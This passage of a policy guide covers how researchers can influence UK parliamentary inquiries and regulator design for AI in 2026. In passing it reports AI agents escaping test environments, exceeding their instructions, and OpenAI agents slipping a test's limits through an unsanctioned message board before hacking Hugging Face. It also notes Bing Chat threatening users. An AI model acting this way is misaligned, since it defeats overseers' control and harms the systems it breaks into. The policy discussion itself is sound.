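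A bill already before Parliament can itself be an opportunity. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in late October that the government had tabled a new clause to the cyber bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the report is accurate and the clause becomes law, the cyber bill could achieve part of what the 2025 promise was for, though it is not an AI bill. However, Burnham told MPs a month later that the bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

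On 29 November, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

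The letter arrived just after a cyber-attack had forced services at the work and pensions department offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham then created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He also proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for public benefit. The Budget had provided another £500 million, which has to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

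A new AI law was not part of it. Asked about a bill, Burnham said that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) noted that the government had no timetable for legislation. The same article dates the government's reply to the human rights committee to 20 November and says that ministers stressed the role of existing regulators. This conflicts with Open Rights Group's complaint of 1 December. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected both a new frontier AI law and a legal duty to test models before release. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) gives the reason that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worried that a new regulator might put the institute's early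 access to American models at risk.

### How well Kingdon's account fits

| Period | Problem | Ready proposal | Political will | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Models whose abilities surprised their makers, with larger ones expected within a year | Government testing, with a taskforce already at work | Strong, from the prime minister | AI Safety Institute |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | Less pressing for ministers, who emphasised AI's economic benefits | A narrow bill, later a wide one | A promise, then delay | No AI bill |
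| Autumn 2026 | Agent incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of access to models | Recommendations from two committees | Strong for spending and coordination, weak for a law | New taskforce, cabinet committee and money, but no AI bill |

The pattern roughly fits Kingdon's model. The institute appeared when all the conditions held, and the bill did not appear when a problem or political will was missing. Autumn 2026 is the most informative case. Ministers had a serious problem and detailed recommendations but still declined to legislate, so a shock does not by itself open a policy window for every proposal.

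Perhaps a simpler explanation is that the size of the request mattered more than the timing. The government moved quickly in this period only where ministers did not need new legislation. The statutory proposals, which needed parliamentary time and could provoke the companies or the United States, stalled under both Starmer and Burnham. An institute that needed an act of Parliament would have been difficult to create between May and November 2023, however worried Sunak was. Size and timing probably both mattered, but three periods in one country are not enough evidence to separate their effects.

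### Submitting early or waiting

A researcher who knows of an open inquiry can submit evidence now or wait for an incident that makes members more receptive. Submitting now is nearly always better, because the researcher can still write to the committee again after an incident, and members will then have some idea who is writing. Waiting also risks missing the deadline for evidence.

Researchers who are prepared also have an advantage when events move as fast as they did in 2026. Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September, and Narayan replied a week later, mentioning the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report on 10 November, eight weeks after Byrne's letter. The human rights committee, which had started before the incidents, took 14 months from its first hearing. A researcher who started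 a submission in mid-September would have had a few weeks at most to influence the faster report.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good proposal takes four months to prepare and ministers stay receptive for two months after a shock. Anyone who starts work when the shock happens will then be too late. The timing in autumn 2026 was similar, with eight weeks between Narayan's October statement and Reynolds's rejection of a new law.

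Evidence submitted early goes out of date. Someone writing a submission in October 2022 could not have discussed ChatGPT, let alone agents that break into government systems. It helps to separate the parts of a submission that should last (what the government cannot currently find out and which powers it lacks) from examples that a researcher can replace in an afternoon.

Officials are also harder to reach in a busy period. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. The letter doesn't establish why, but an outside researcher trying to meet the institute's staff during a crisis should expect at least as much difficulty.

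### Inquiries near an election

The 2024 report was badly timed because the government it addressed was about to lose office and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, was leaving Parliament. The reply took more than seven months instead of two. Replies are also least reliable in the last session before an election.

The change of government helped in one way, because incoming ministers could agree that the previous approach was inadequate without admitting a mistake of their own. Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, so it would probably have agreed with much of the report regardless of who wrote it. Researchers may therefore achieve more by working on party manifestos than by working on a committee in the final months before an election, and a report published in those months is best written for whichever party wins.

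The current British Parliament must dissolve by 9 July 2029. If an inquiry takes 14 months and the government replies two months later, the inquiry would have to begin by about March 2028 for the reply to arrive before dissolution, and earlier if the prime minister calls an early election. Governments often reply late, so it would be sensible to allow another six months. The first year after an election is also an attractive time to begin, because new committees are choosing subjects and ministers have years left to carry out the recommendations they accept.

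Political change does not require a general election. Burnham replaced Starmer without one, and within months the AI minister was attending cabinet and a taskforce was reporting to the prime minister. A reshuffle can just as easily do damage, as Kyle's departure may have done. Relying on one sympathetic minister is risky, and a promise is safer once officials, other ministers and the relevant committee also take an interest in it.

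### Keeping a proposal ready

A minister under pressure needs something to announce, often within days, so researchers should work out beforehand what that could be. A useful proposal names the department responsible, the number of staff, the cost in the first year and afterwards, and any legal power required. It should also come in more than one version, perhaps one that ministers can start on their own authority, one that would fit as an amendment to a bill already in Parliament, and one that needs its own act. In autumn 2026, the first had a good chance of succeeding, the second had some chance, and the third had very little.

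The costing for a small body can be simple. If 50 specialists each cost £150,000 a year including overheads (again an invented figure), the body would cost £7.5 million a year, excluding computing. Officials will change the numbers, but that is much faster than designing an institution from a paragraph calling for "robust oversight".

A small start may be enough. Narayan (2026) used the example of the 1833 factory inspectorate in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the same day as the October statement. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate had only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this insufficient, but argued that it established the principle that government must protect people from the harms of new technology. The AI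 Security Institute also started smaller and now has more than 100 technical specialists.

Researchers can prepare for several scheduled openings without guessing when the next incident will happen. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants agreement on the Manchester Compact at the leaders' summit that November. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before then. Budgets and King's Speeches also provide regular openings.

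### The case against waiting for a crisis

Some people who work on AI risk expect governments to act only after a disaster, and conclude that serious proposals should wait for one. The British record partly supports this view. Ministers made their promise about the institute in a fairly quiet period and did not keep it, and the incidents of 2026 prompted more activity in three months than there had been in the previous eighteen.

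An institution meant to prevent AI disasters comes too late if it begins work only after the serious accident that justified it, and some accidents with advanced AI may not be reversible. An accident that would prompt lawmakers to act is also not guaranteed to occur. If the chance of one were one in four each year, there would still be about a 32 per cent chance of none in four years, which is most of a Parliament. Incidents were more frequent than that in 2026, but few involved risks such as biological weapons or biased welfare decisions.

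The type of crisis also influences the type of institution. The incidents of 2026 mainly involved hacking and agents that exceeded their instructions, and much of the government's response reasonably dealt with cyber defence and incident response. That response does little for researchers who study other dangers, and researchers who wait for a crisis cannot choose which kind occurs.

A crisis can also strengthen the case against regulation. In 2026, better models made the risks more alarming but also made access to those models more valuable to Britain. Reynolds could therefore cite the technology's importance as a reason to avoid a law that American companies or the White House might dislike. Only days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm, but ministers drew a different conclusion from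 the warnings they heard.

Governments can act on a new technology without a disaster, although they tend to be slow. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, gave the Lords inquiry the example of fertility treatment. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, a committee under Mary Warnock worked through the ethics, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Innes called those 12 years a luxury and doubted that governments would have as long with AI. This is an argument for starting before a crisis, since a deliberate process will take time even if it begins afterwards.

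In a crisis, ministers also turn to people they already know. Before speaking to the Liaison Committee, Burnham had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and received a letter from the institute's directors. The institute could give that advice because Sunak had set it up three years earlier, when the worst risks were still mostly forecasts. Burnham told the committee that the institute was "really helping us in this particular moment". If Sunak had waited until AI agents broke into government systems, Burnham would have had to rely much more on the companies' account of the danger.

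## Deciding what kind of body to ask for

"A new AI body" can mean a laboratory with no powers or a regulator that can take products off the market. If a recommendation leaves this open, ministers will probably choose the cheaper version, so a researcher should settle it before drafting. There are five main options:

- a testing institute without legal powers;
- a new regulator for frontier AI only;
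- a single regulator for all AI;
- more powers for existing regulators;
- a testing institute that becomes a regulator.

Two British committees faced this choice in autumn 2026 and came to different answers, mostly because they were worried about different harms.

### Three designs for Britain

The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from the harms AI does to people. Witnesses told it about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and Minority Ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Few of these harms require a frontier model, so the committee asked for one independent statutory regulator to cover all AI. In its press notice, the committee said the regulator would take complaints from the public, monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and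 punish wrongdoing. According to Rijo, it would also be able to pull systems off the market.

Riskier systems would face stricter obligations. AI for shopping or planning social events would face light requirements, while a system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for such risks, and the committee thought the European Union's AI Act could be a starting point for defining those duties. It wanted Parliament to put broad principles in its own act and leave the details to codes, which are quicker to change.

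The committee also wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers emotions. Rijo quotes a passage that extends the ban to very powerful systems, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) and superintelligence, if they risk widespread and very serious harm. One such risk is that a system could "evade effective human control". A regulator for all AI would therefore have to understand the most advanced models as well as recruitment software.

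The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with the developers and the AI agents that had escaped from test environments that year. It found ten gaps in the British framework. It said that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute did not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public testers disagreed about safety. But it also said that this cooperation and the institute's access to talent "must be protected and strengthened". Together these points favour giving the missing powers to a regulator separate from the institute. The committee doubted that any single approach would be enough, and also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

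The campaign group ControlAI, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, would instead turn the institute into the regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

1. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train. They would have to submit plans for reducing risks, including how they would shut a system down.
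2. Data centres and cloud providers with a capacity above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
3. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover many data centres that could never train a frontier model on a useful timescale. A data centre at the licence threshold of 10^17 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train one model at the training threshold of 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so about 100 of them would require a licence. One reason to cover these smaller facilities is that a developer could spread training across several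 sites, but the regulator would have many more licences to handle.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, with stricter rules for higher risks | Mainly frontier AI | Large models, large computing facilities and applications built on licensed models |
| Powers | Codes of practice, prior approval, sanctions, withdrawal of systems | Finds a lack of powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt deployment | Licences, bans on dangerous capabilities, shutdown orders |
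| Independence | Independent statutory regulator | Government decides which risks are acceptable and answers to Parliament | Independent regulator under a government department, with a board that sets thresholds |
| Funding | No figure in the committee's summary | No figure in the committee's summary, though it wants government to resource technical skills | None given |

The table shows a disagreement about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The business committee wanted elected ministers to decide, with expert advice. ControlAI would let a board define the thresholds and order shutdowns. This would protect those decisions from a minister anxious for investment, but it would also put them further from voters. Anyone who recommends an "independent" regulator should specify which decisions ministers would no longer make.

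### Which problems need a regulator

The business committee's ten gaps are a useful test of what kind of body to ask for, because a new regulator is an expensive way to fill some of them. The right-hand column below is a judgement about the smallest change that would make a real difference to each gap.

| Gap | Smallest useful change |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Ministers publish one, with advice from a testing institute |
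| No legal power to obtain access to models | An act gives a minister or public body that right |
| No independent check on safety claims | An institute tests the models that companies provide |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | A regulator inspects developers |
| No safety evidence required before release | A regulator assesses the evidence |
| No mandatory incident reporting | An act requires companies to report to an existing body |
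| No power to restrict or halt deployment | An act lets a regulator or minister give orders |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A regulator approves releases in advance |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Parliament changes the law that courts apply |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Parliament changes employment law |

Only four of the ten clearly call for something like a regulator, and a minister could exercise one of those four powers. The other six need a policy decision, a testing body or a change in the law. A researcher whose main concern is whistleblowers, for example, has little reason to make their protection depend on a new institution. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on the day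 its inquiry opened. Parliament could protect people like them without creating a new body.

Irreversible release is harder to regulate. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone copy and run it. The committee noted that Chinese developers are publishing more such models, which are difficult to control afterwards. A British regulator could stop a British company from publishing weights, but an order to a company abroad might have no effect, and withdrawing the weights after publication would not remove the copies other people had made.

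### Testing institute, frontier regulator or single regulator

A testing institute is the quickest of these bodies to create. It lets the government find out what models can do before deciding how to regulate them, which helps when officials know much less than the companies. Its weakness is that nobody has to act on the results. Britain's institute said it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions about release, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an account of the Commons science committee's 2024 report on AI governance. The committee wanted the institute to disclose which models it had tested, what it had found and whether it had asked for changes.

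WiredGov reports that the same committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. This is easy to add to a modest recommendation, because ministers can publish a list without legislation. Being named puts some pressure on companies, but very little on those that don't care about their reputation.

A frontier regulator would have only a few companies to supervise, so a small expert staff could know each one well and leave ordinary businesses alone. But firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The regulator's main leverage over them would be the threat to keep a product out of the British market, which would also deprive British users of it. The regulator would also miss harm from cheap or old systems, including much of what the human rights committee heard about.

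A single regulator could cover both. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, so people can suffer harm and get no redress. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty AI system may not know whether to complain under discrimination, data protection or employment law, and it would help to have one place to go. But AI is becoming part of most industries, and a regulator for all of it would need to understand policing, medicine and banking as well as frontier models. It would also have to share responsibilities with the existing regulators. This is probably the largest of the five requests, and judging by the British record, large requests are unlikely to succeed.

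### The case for regulating AI where it is used

British ministers have generally preferred to leave most AI to the regulators that already oversee each industry. This makes sense for many uses, because the same language model can write an advertisement or summarise a patient's records, and mistakes in the two tasks have very different consequences. A health regulator already knows what harms patients and has powers over hospitals, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn what causes harm in every industry.

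Ministers also see Britain mainly as a user of AI. Narayan said in the Business and Trade Committee's July transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), that the government was mostly trying to spread AI through the economy rather than spend heavily on its own frontier language model. Narayan added that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features". A country in that position has more control over how its hospitals and employers use AI than over how American companies train it.

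Some committees have worked within this approach. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* records that in 2024 the Lords inquiry into large language models called for investigatory and sanctioning powers for some existing regulators, cross-industry guidelines and a legal review of liability. Lord Kamall mentioned at a hearing that techUK, which represents technology companies, was happy with regulation by context, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers had gaps. Asking ministers to give named regulators specific new powers is a smaller request than asking them to create a regulator, and they can accept it without abandoning their policy.

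The human rights committee objects that this approach puts responsibility in the wrong place. A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't see how the developer trained the underlying model, let alone correct it. The committee found that existing law applies mainly at the point of use, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. If one model has a flaw, a dozen regulators may have to discover it separately. In a December 2025 debate, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that regulators can audit a service provided by people but have no equivalent way to enforce the rules on AI tools (Hansard, 2025).

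Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the product. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. No hospital, bank or employer had deployed those agents, so it is hard to see which industry regulator could have prevented the incident. Regulating AI where it is used can work well for biased recruitment software but still leave this gap. A researcher could reasonably support both kinds of recommendation.

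### Whether legal powers would cost the institute its access

ControlAI's approach is attractive because the institute already has specialist staff and working relationships with the leading companies, while a separate regulator would have to hire similar people. ControlAI also argues that the government has already promised to make the institute a statutory body. But a body can have its own act of Parliament and still only test and advise, and ministers had not promised to let the institute license companies or shut down models.

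The main argument against giving the body enforcement powers is that companies would share less with it. A company takes a commercial risk when it lends an outsider an unreleased model. If the outsider can also fine the company or delay the model's launch, the company's lawyers have a good reason to disclose only what the law requires. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make its engineers explain an odd result candidly or mention a problem nobody asked about.

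A rough calculation shows when that loss would be worth accepting. Suppose the institute now tests a share *s* of the important models in full depth, and a legal power would let it test all of them at a fraction *d* of that depth. The power increases the total amount of useful testing if *d* is greater than *s*. If companies already provide nine models in ten, compulsory testing has to keep more than 90 per cent of its depth to be an improvement. If they provide only half, it has to keep more than 50 per cent.

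This treats all models as equally important. A company that refuses is more likely to be rushing or hiding something, so the missing models probably matter more than average, which favours compulsion. In 2024 the committee asked for a list of tested models, which suggests that outsiders could not estimate *s* at the time, and any estimate of *d* is largely guesswork.

The real-world evidence is thin. The institute had no legal powers over companies when it lost access to new American models in September 2026, so lacking them did not protect its access. But the companies were responding to a White House request, and a British right of access would have forced them to choose between two governments. They might well have chosen their own. The episode mostly suggests that relations with Washington affect access at least as much as the institute's legal status does. *The UK's AI Security Institute*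 (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

Air safety offers a better model than either extreme. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence by law, but its job is to find causes, not to assign blame or punish anyone. A separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, licenses airlines and enforces the rules. This suggests that the power to punish discourages candour more than the power to see evidence does. An AI testing institute could likewise have a legal right of access, while another body could fine companies or stop a release.

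That arrangement needs a rule about what the institute tells the regulator. If it shares everything, companies will be as cautious with it as they are with the regulator, but if it shares nothing, the regulator has to repeat the tests or act without the results. One workable compromise is to publish a list of findings the institute must report, such as a model escaping its test environment, and keep ordinary research results confidential.

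Staffing is another reason for separation. Many people who can test frontier models could earn more by building them, and some presumably join the institute for the research and the early access. They might be less willing to prepare enforcement cases. A regulator also needs stricter rules on conflicts of interest. In the same letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds cutting-edge research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. A testing institute gets much of its knowledge from people who move between companies and government, but such moves would damage confidence in a regulator. Separate bodies can have different rules, but they would compete for the same few specialists.

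For Britain, the better request is probably a legal right of access for the institute, with enforcement left to a small separate regulator. This arrangement would keep most of what already works, and Parliament could grant the right of access even if ministers refuse the regulator. But in a country with no testing body and little voluntary access to lose, a single body responsible for both testing and enforcement would be simpler and need fewer specialists.

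### Writing the recommendation

Suppose a researcher decides to ask for a separate frontier regulator. An invented recommendation might read:

> The Minister for AI should introduce a bill by 31 December 2027 to create a Frontier AI Regulator. The regulator should require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to give the AI Security Institute access to new models before release. It should be able to delay a release for up to 60 days while it investigates. The Treasury should provide £20 million a year for three years, after which a levy on developers should fund the regulator.

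The body's function comes first because its powers depend on it, and "AI safety" is too vague to define that function. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that the government has interpreted the term as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, accidental or deliberate, and that people still disagree about what the risks are. A body with that remit could spend its whole budget on chatbot scams. The invented recommendation limits the regulator to frontier developers, and a full draft would also define "frontier" and specify who could update the definition. ControlAI's fixed threshold is clear, but it will need revising as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

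Each power should be specific enough that a lawyer could draft it and a company could tell whether it had complied. "Strong oversight" is too vague, but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would work. It also helps to limit each power. Ministers will find a 60-day delay easier to defend than an indefinite one, and the law can require the regulator to apply to a court for more time.

A body's legal basis depends on the powers it needs. This regulator needs an act, so the recommendation is for a bill. If the researcher would also accept a body without statutory powers, that should be a separate recommendation. Otherwise the government can create the weaker body and say it has accepted the proposal in part.

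A proposal for a new body needs a budget and a source of funding. In this example, 80 staff at £150,000 each would cost £12 million, leaving £8 million of a £20 million budget for computing, legal work and premises. A levy makes the regulator less dependent on the Treasury but more dependent on the companies. If eight developers each paid £2.5 million, the regulator would lose an eighth of its budget when one left. Britain's data protection regulator avoids this problem by collecting small fees from a great many organisations. A frontier regulator would collect from only a few companies, so it would need a reserve or a Treasury guarantee.

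Somebody also has to be responsible for the new body. ControlAI's paper places its proposed regulator under the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists under that name. Since July 2026, Narayan has held the AI post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It is therefore safer to name the minister responsible for AI than a department, and to name the Treasury too if the proposal needs money.

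The deadline should be for something outsiders can observe, such as the introduction of a bill or the appointment of a chief executive. A minister who agrees to "bring forward proposals in due course" has no deadline to miss. If the bill is due by 31 December 2027, the committee can call the minister back in January 2028 and ask why it hasn't been introduced.

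## Preparing written and oral evidence

Few committee members are specialists in AI. They have some months to learn the subject, and then have to defend their recommendations to a minister whose officials understand AI better than they do. A researcher who wants them to adopt a recommendation has to give them the facts and reasons they need to defend it. Most of that work goes into a short written submission, but researchers can also speak at a hearing, answer follow-up questions, and brief members and their staff.

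### Writing the submission

The committee's own questions make the best outline for a submission. Staff drafting a chapter on liability will look for evidence on liability, and an answer under the committee's heading is easy to find. Kiden and colleagues, the eight researchers who wrote to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2025, copied questions from the call for evidence into their document and answered them in 24 numbered paragraphs. Numbering lets a committee cite an exact passage. A submission need not answer every question, so a researcher with something useful to say about only one should answer only that one.

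The UK Parliament's guidance for Commons inquiries recommends that written evidence be no longer than 3,000 words, unless the call for evidence sets a different limit. It also advises starting with a summary, stating who is writing and why, and including any recommendations for the committee. The Australian Senate is less strict about form and accepts letters, but it asks people to address the terms of reference and to summarise long submissions.

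These limits are worth respecting even when nobody enforces them. If the human rights committee's 70 or so submissions each ran to 2,500 words, reading them all would take nearly 12 hours at 250 words a minute. Many members probably rely on a staff summary and the opening of the submissions that interest them, so the first page should include the request and the main reason for it.

Researchers should also check the publication rules before they post anything online. Both parliaments ask people not to publish a submission until the committee has accepted and released it. Once a committee has accepted evidence, parliamentary privilege protects it from defamation claims, but the privilege does not cover a copy on the writer's own website. This matters if the submission criticises a named company. Committees also prefer new material, so someone with a finished paper should write a short document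 about what the paper means for the inquiry, and cite it.

A submission works best when it makes one request. Kiden and colleagues' summary has eight points, including age checks on asylum seekers, copyright, consent for public datasets and liability for accidents. This suited a broad inquiry, but a reader can't tell which point mattered most to them. One request was that the government's AI plan "clearly outline human rights issues", which a minister could satisfy by adding a paragraph. A researcher who wants a new institution should ask for it in words the committee could copy into its report, and use the rest of the submission to justify it. The submission can include a cheaper version as a fallback. Unrelated ideas are better left out or put in a separate submission.

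### Showing how sure a finding is

Kiden and colleagues' section on age checks is a useful example. The British government had announced plans to use software to estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces. The researchers cited studies in which children who had lived through trauma showed signs of faster biological ageing, and argued that the software could therefore mistake children for adults. They also reported critics' warnings that nobody had independently evaluated the technology in wider real-world use.

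The claims in that argument are not equally strong. The studies measured biological ageing in children. That the ageing shows in their faces, and that software reads it as extra years, is an inference. How often the software would misclassify a child was unknown, because nobody had done the evaluation. The researchers asked only for caution, which is about what such evidence supports, but they could have shown members where it was thin. An invented version might read:

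> Several studies have found faster biological ageing in children who lived through violence. We think age-estimation software will probably judge some of these children to be adults, but nobody has tested this on asylum seekers. We would change our view if an independent trial found that the software made no more errors with them than with other children.

Someone reporting tests of AI models should give the model, the date and the number of attempts. If a model escapes from a test environment in three of 50 attempts, the observed rate is 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 per cent. If it never escapes in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Neither result measures how often the model would escape in ordinary use, where people set it different tasks.

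Politicians may still use evidence that admits doubt, though researchers sometimes worry that such admissions will lose them the argument. Burnham read parts of the AI Security Institute's letter aloud to senior MPs even though its directors had described themselves as "highly uncertain". The letter came from the government's own experts during a crisis, and an outsider who admitted the same doubt might be trusted less. But overstating a finding is also risky, because a member who discovers one exaggeration has a good reason to discount the rest of the evidence.

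### How much evidence to require before acting

Some opponents of AI legislation argue that the evidence of risk is too weak. In 2024, several members of Congress from California opposed a state bill on advanced models, saying there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties, and the governor vetoed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and similar statements. In the most careful of these, Bommasani and colleagues (17 authors) argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal policy".

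Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence leans towards inaction:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on it.
- Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler bias in its associations often survives.
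- A new kind of accident leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.
- Technology companies employ or fund many of the people who do the research.

They conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 such objectives.

Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries is weaker than it looks. Those companies called for more research and turned out to be wrong, but people also call for more research into dangers that turn out to be small, and historians have less reason to write about those cases. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they do not refute it.

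The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted incident reporting, monitoring and testing, though they did not say what regulators should do about them. Either group could support a testing institute. The real dispute is about expensive or restrictive measures, and a simple formula helps to show why. A measure is worth its cost if

p × r × H > C

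where p is the probability of the harm without the measure, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost.

In an invented example, a harm would cost £10 billion. A testing institute that costs £50 million and removes 10 per cent of the risk is worthwhile if the harm is more than 5 per cent likely. A licensing system that costs £2 billion, mostly through delayed products, and removes 40 per cent of the risk is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 50 per cent likely. The same evidence could easily justify the institute but not the licensing system. The institute would also help the government estimate how likely the harm is, which strengthens the case for creating it first.

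But if the harm is £1 trillion, the licences are worthwhile at a probability of only 0.5 per cent. The answer then depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who think such estimates are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Others reply that ministers who do nothing are implicitly estimating the probability as close to zero. More data won't settle this soon, so a researcher who asks for strong powers should state the assumption instead of implying that the experiments prove it.

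Some of the evidence has changed since 2025. AI agents have now broken into real computer systems, so a witness can use actual cases to describe that risk. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological weapons, and a witness should not present the break-ins as evidence of that risk.

### Who gets a hearing

A submission should name anyone willing to give oral evidence and say which questions they can answer. Privacy International, a campaign group, was invited to appear after it sent written evidence, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Kiden also appeared after submitting written evidence, and in Australia the charity Good Ancestors gave oral evidence to the Senate's AI inquiry. Most people who submit evidence will not be invited, partly because committees also hear from regulators, companies and ministers.

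Marc Geddes's 2018 study of House of Commons witnesses covered the 2013–14 session, when more than 3,000 witnesses appeared before committees and only about a quarter were women. A count like this can't show how much of the imbalance arose because committees chose narrowly and how much because they invited the people who ran the relevant organisations.

Being known to a committee probably helps a researcher get invited. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023. The chair greeted Birtwistle with "It is very nice to see you again" and mentioned that they had recently sat on a panel together. Two years later Birtwistle gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on the same panel as Kiden, according to the transcript. Birtwistle's institute had published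 detailed research on AI regulation, so merit may explain both invitations. Still, an unknown researcher would benefit from contacting committee staff before they draw up the witness list.

The largest study of witnesses, by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers 74,082 US congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some types of witness gave more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affected how much committees relied on outsiders and which outsiders they chose. A chair may therefore invite witnesses to support a position the chair already holds, not only to learn from them. Witnesses should find out what the chair has said about the subject before accepting.

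### Whether companies dominate

A common worry is that technology companies fill the witness list and persuade committees not to regulate them. The companies have full-time policy staff, money, and information about their own models that nobody else can supply. According to UK Parliament, executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence on the last day of the human rights inquiry, when researchers who had appeared in the autumn were not there to dispute their claims.

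The human rights committee was not obviously persuaded. In its report, it complained of "far too much freedom" for powerful technology companies to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. In the 2023 Lords hearing, the trade association techUK gave evidence alongside two research institutes, and its witness, Katherine Holden, asked for more money for regulators and a coordinating body independent of ministers. The number of witnesses from industry and from research would not have reliably predicted Holden's requests or the human rights committee's conclusions.

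Leaving companies out would also make inquiries worse, because a public hearing is one of the few places where an executive has to answer an MP's question about safety. Researchers can read the transcript and send a short supplementary note about any claim that is wrong or that the company could support with data it has not released. They should declare their own interests too, such as a grant from an AI company or the hope of working at the institute they are recommending.

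### Answering questions

Witnesses get less time than most expect. Kiden and two other witnesses answered questions 17 to 27 in a session with ten committee members. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of the minister's appearance, ends at question 111, so Kiden's panel answered about a tenth of the inquiry's questions. Each witness should decide beforehand which one point they want in the transcript, and make it in the first answer where it fits.

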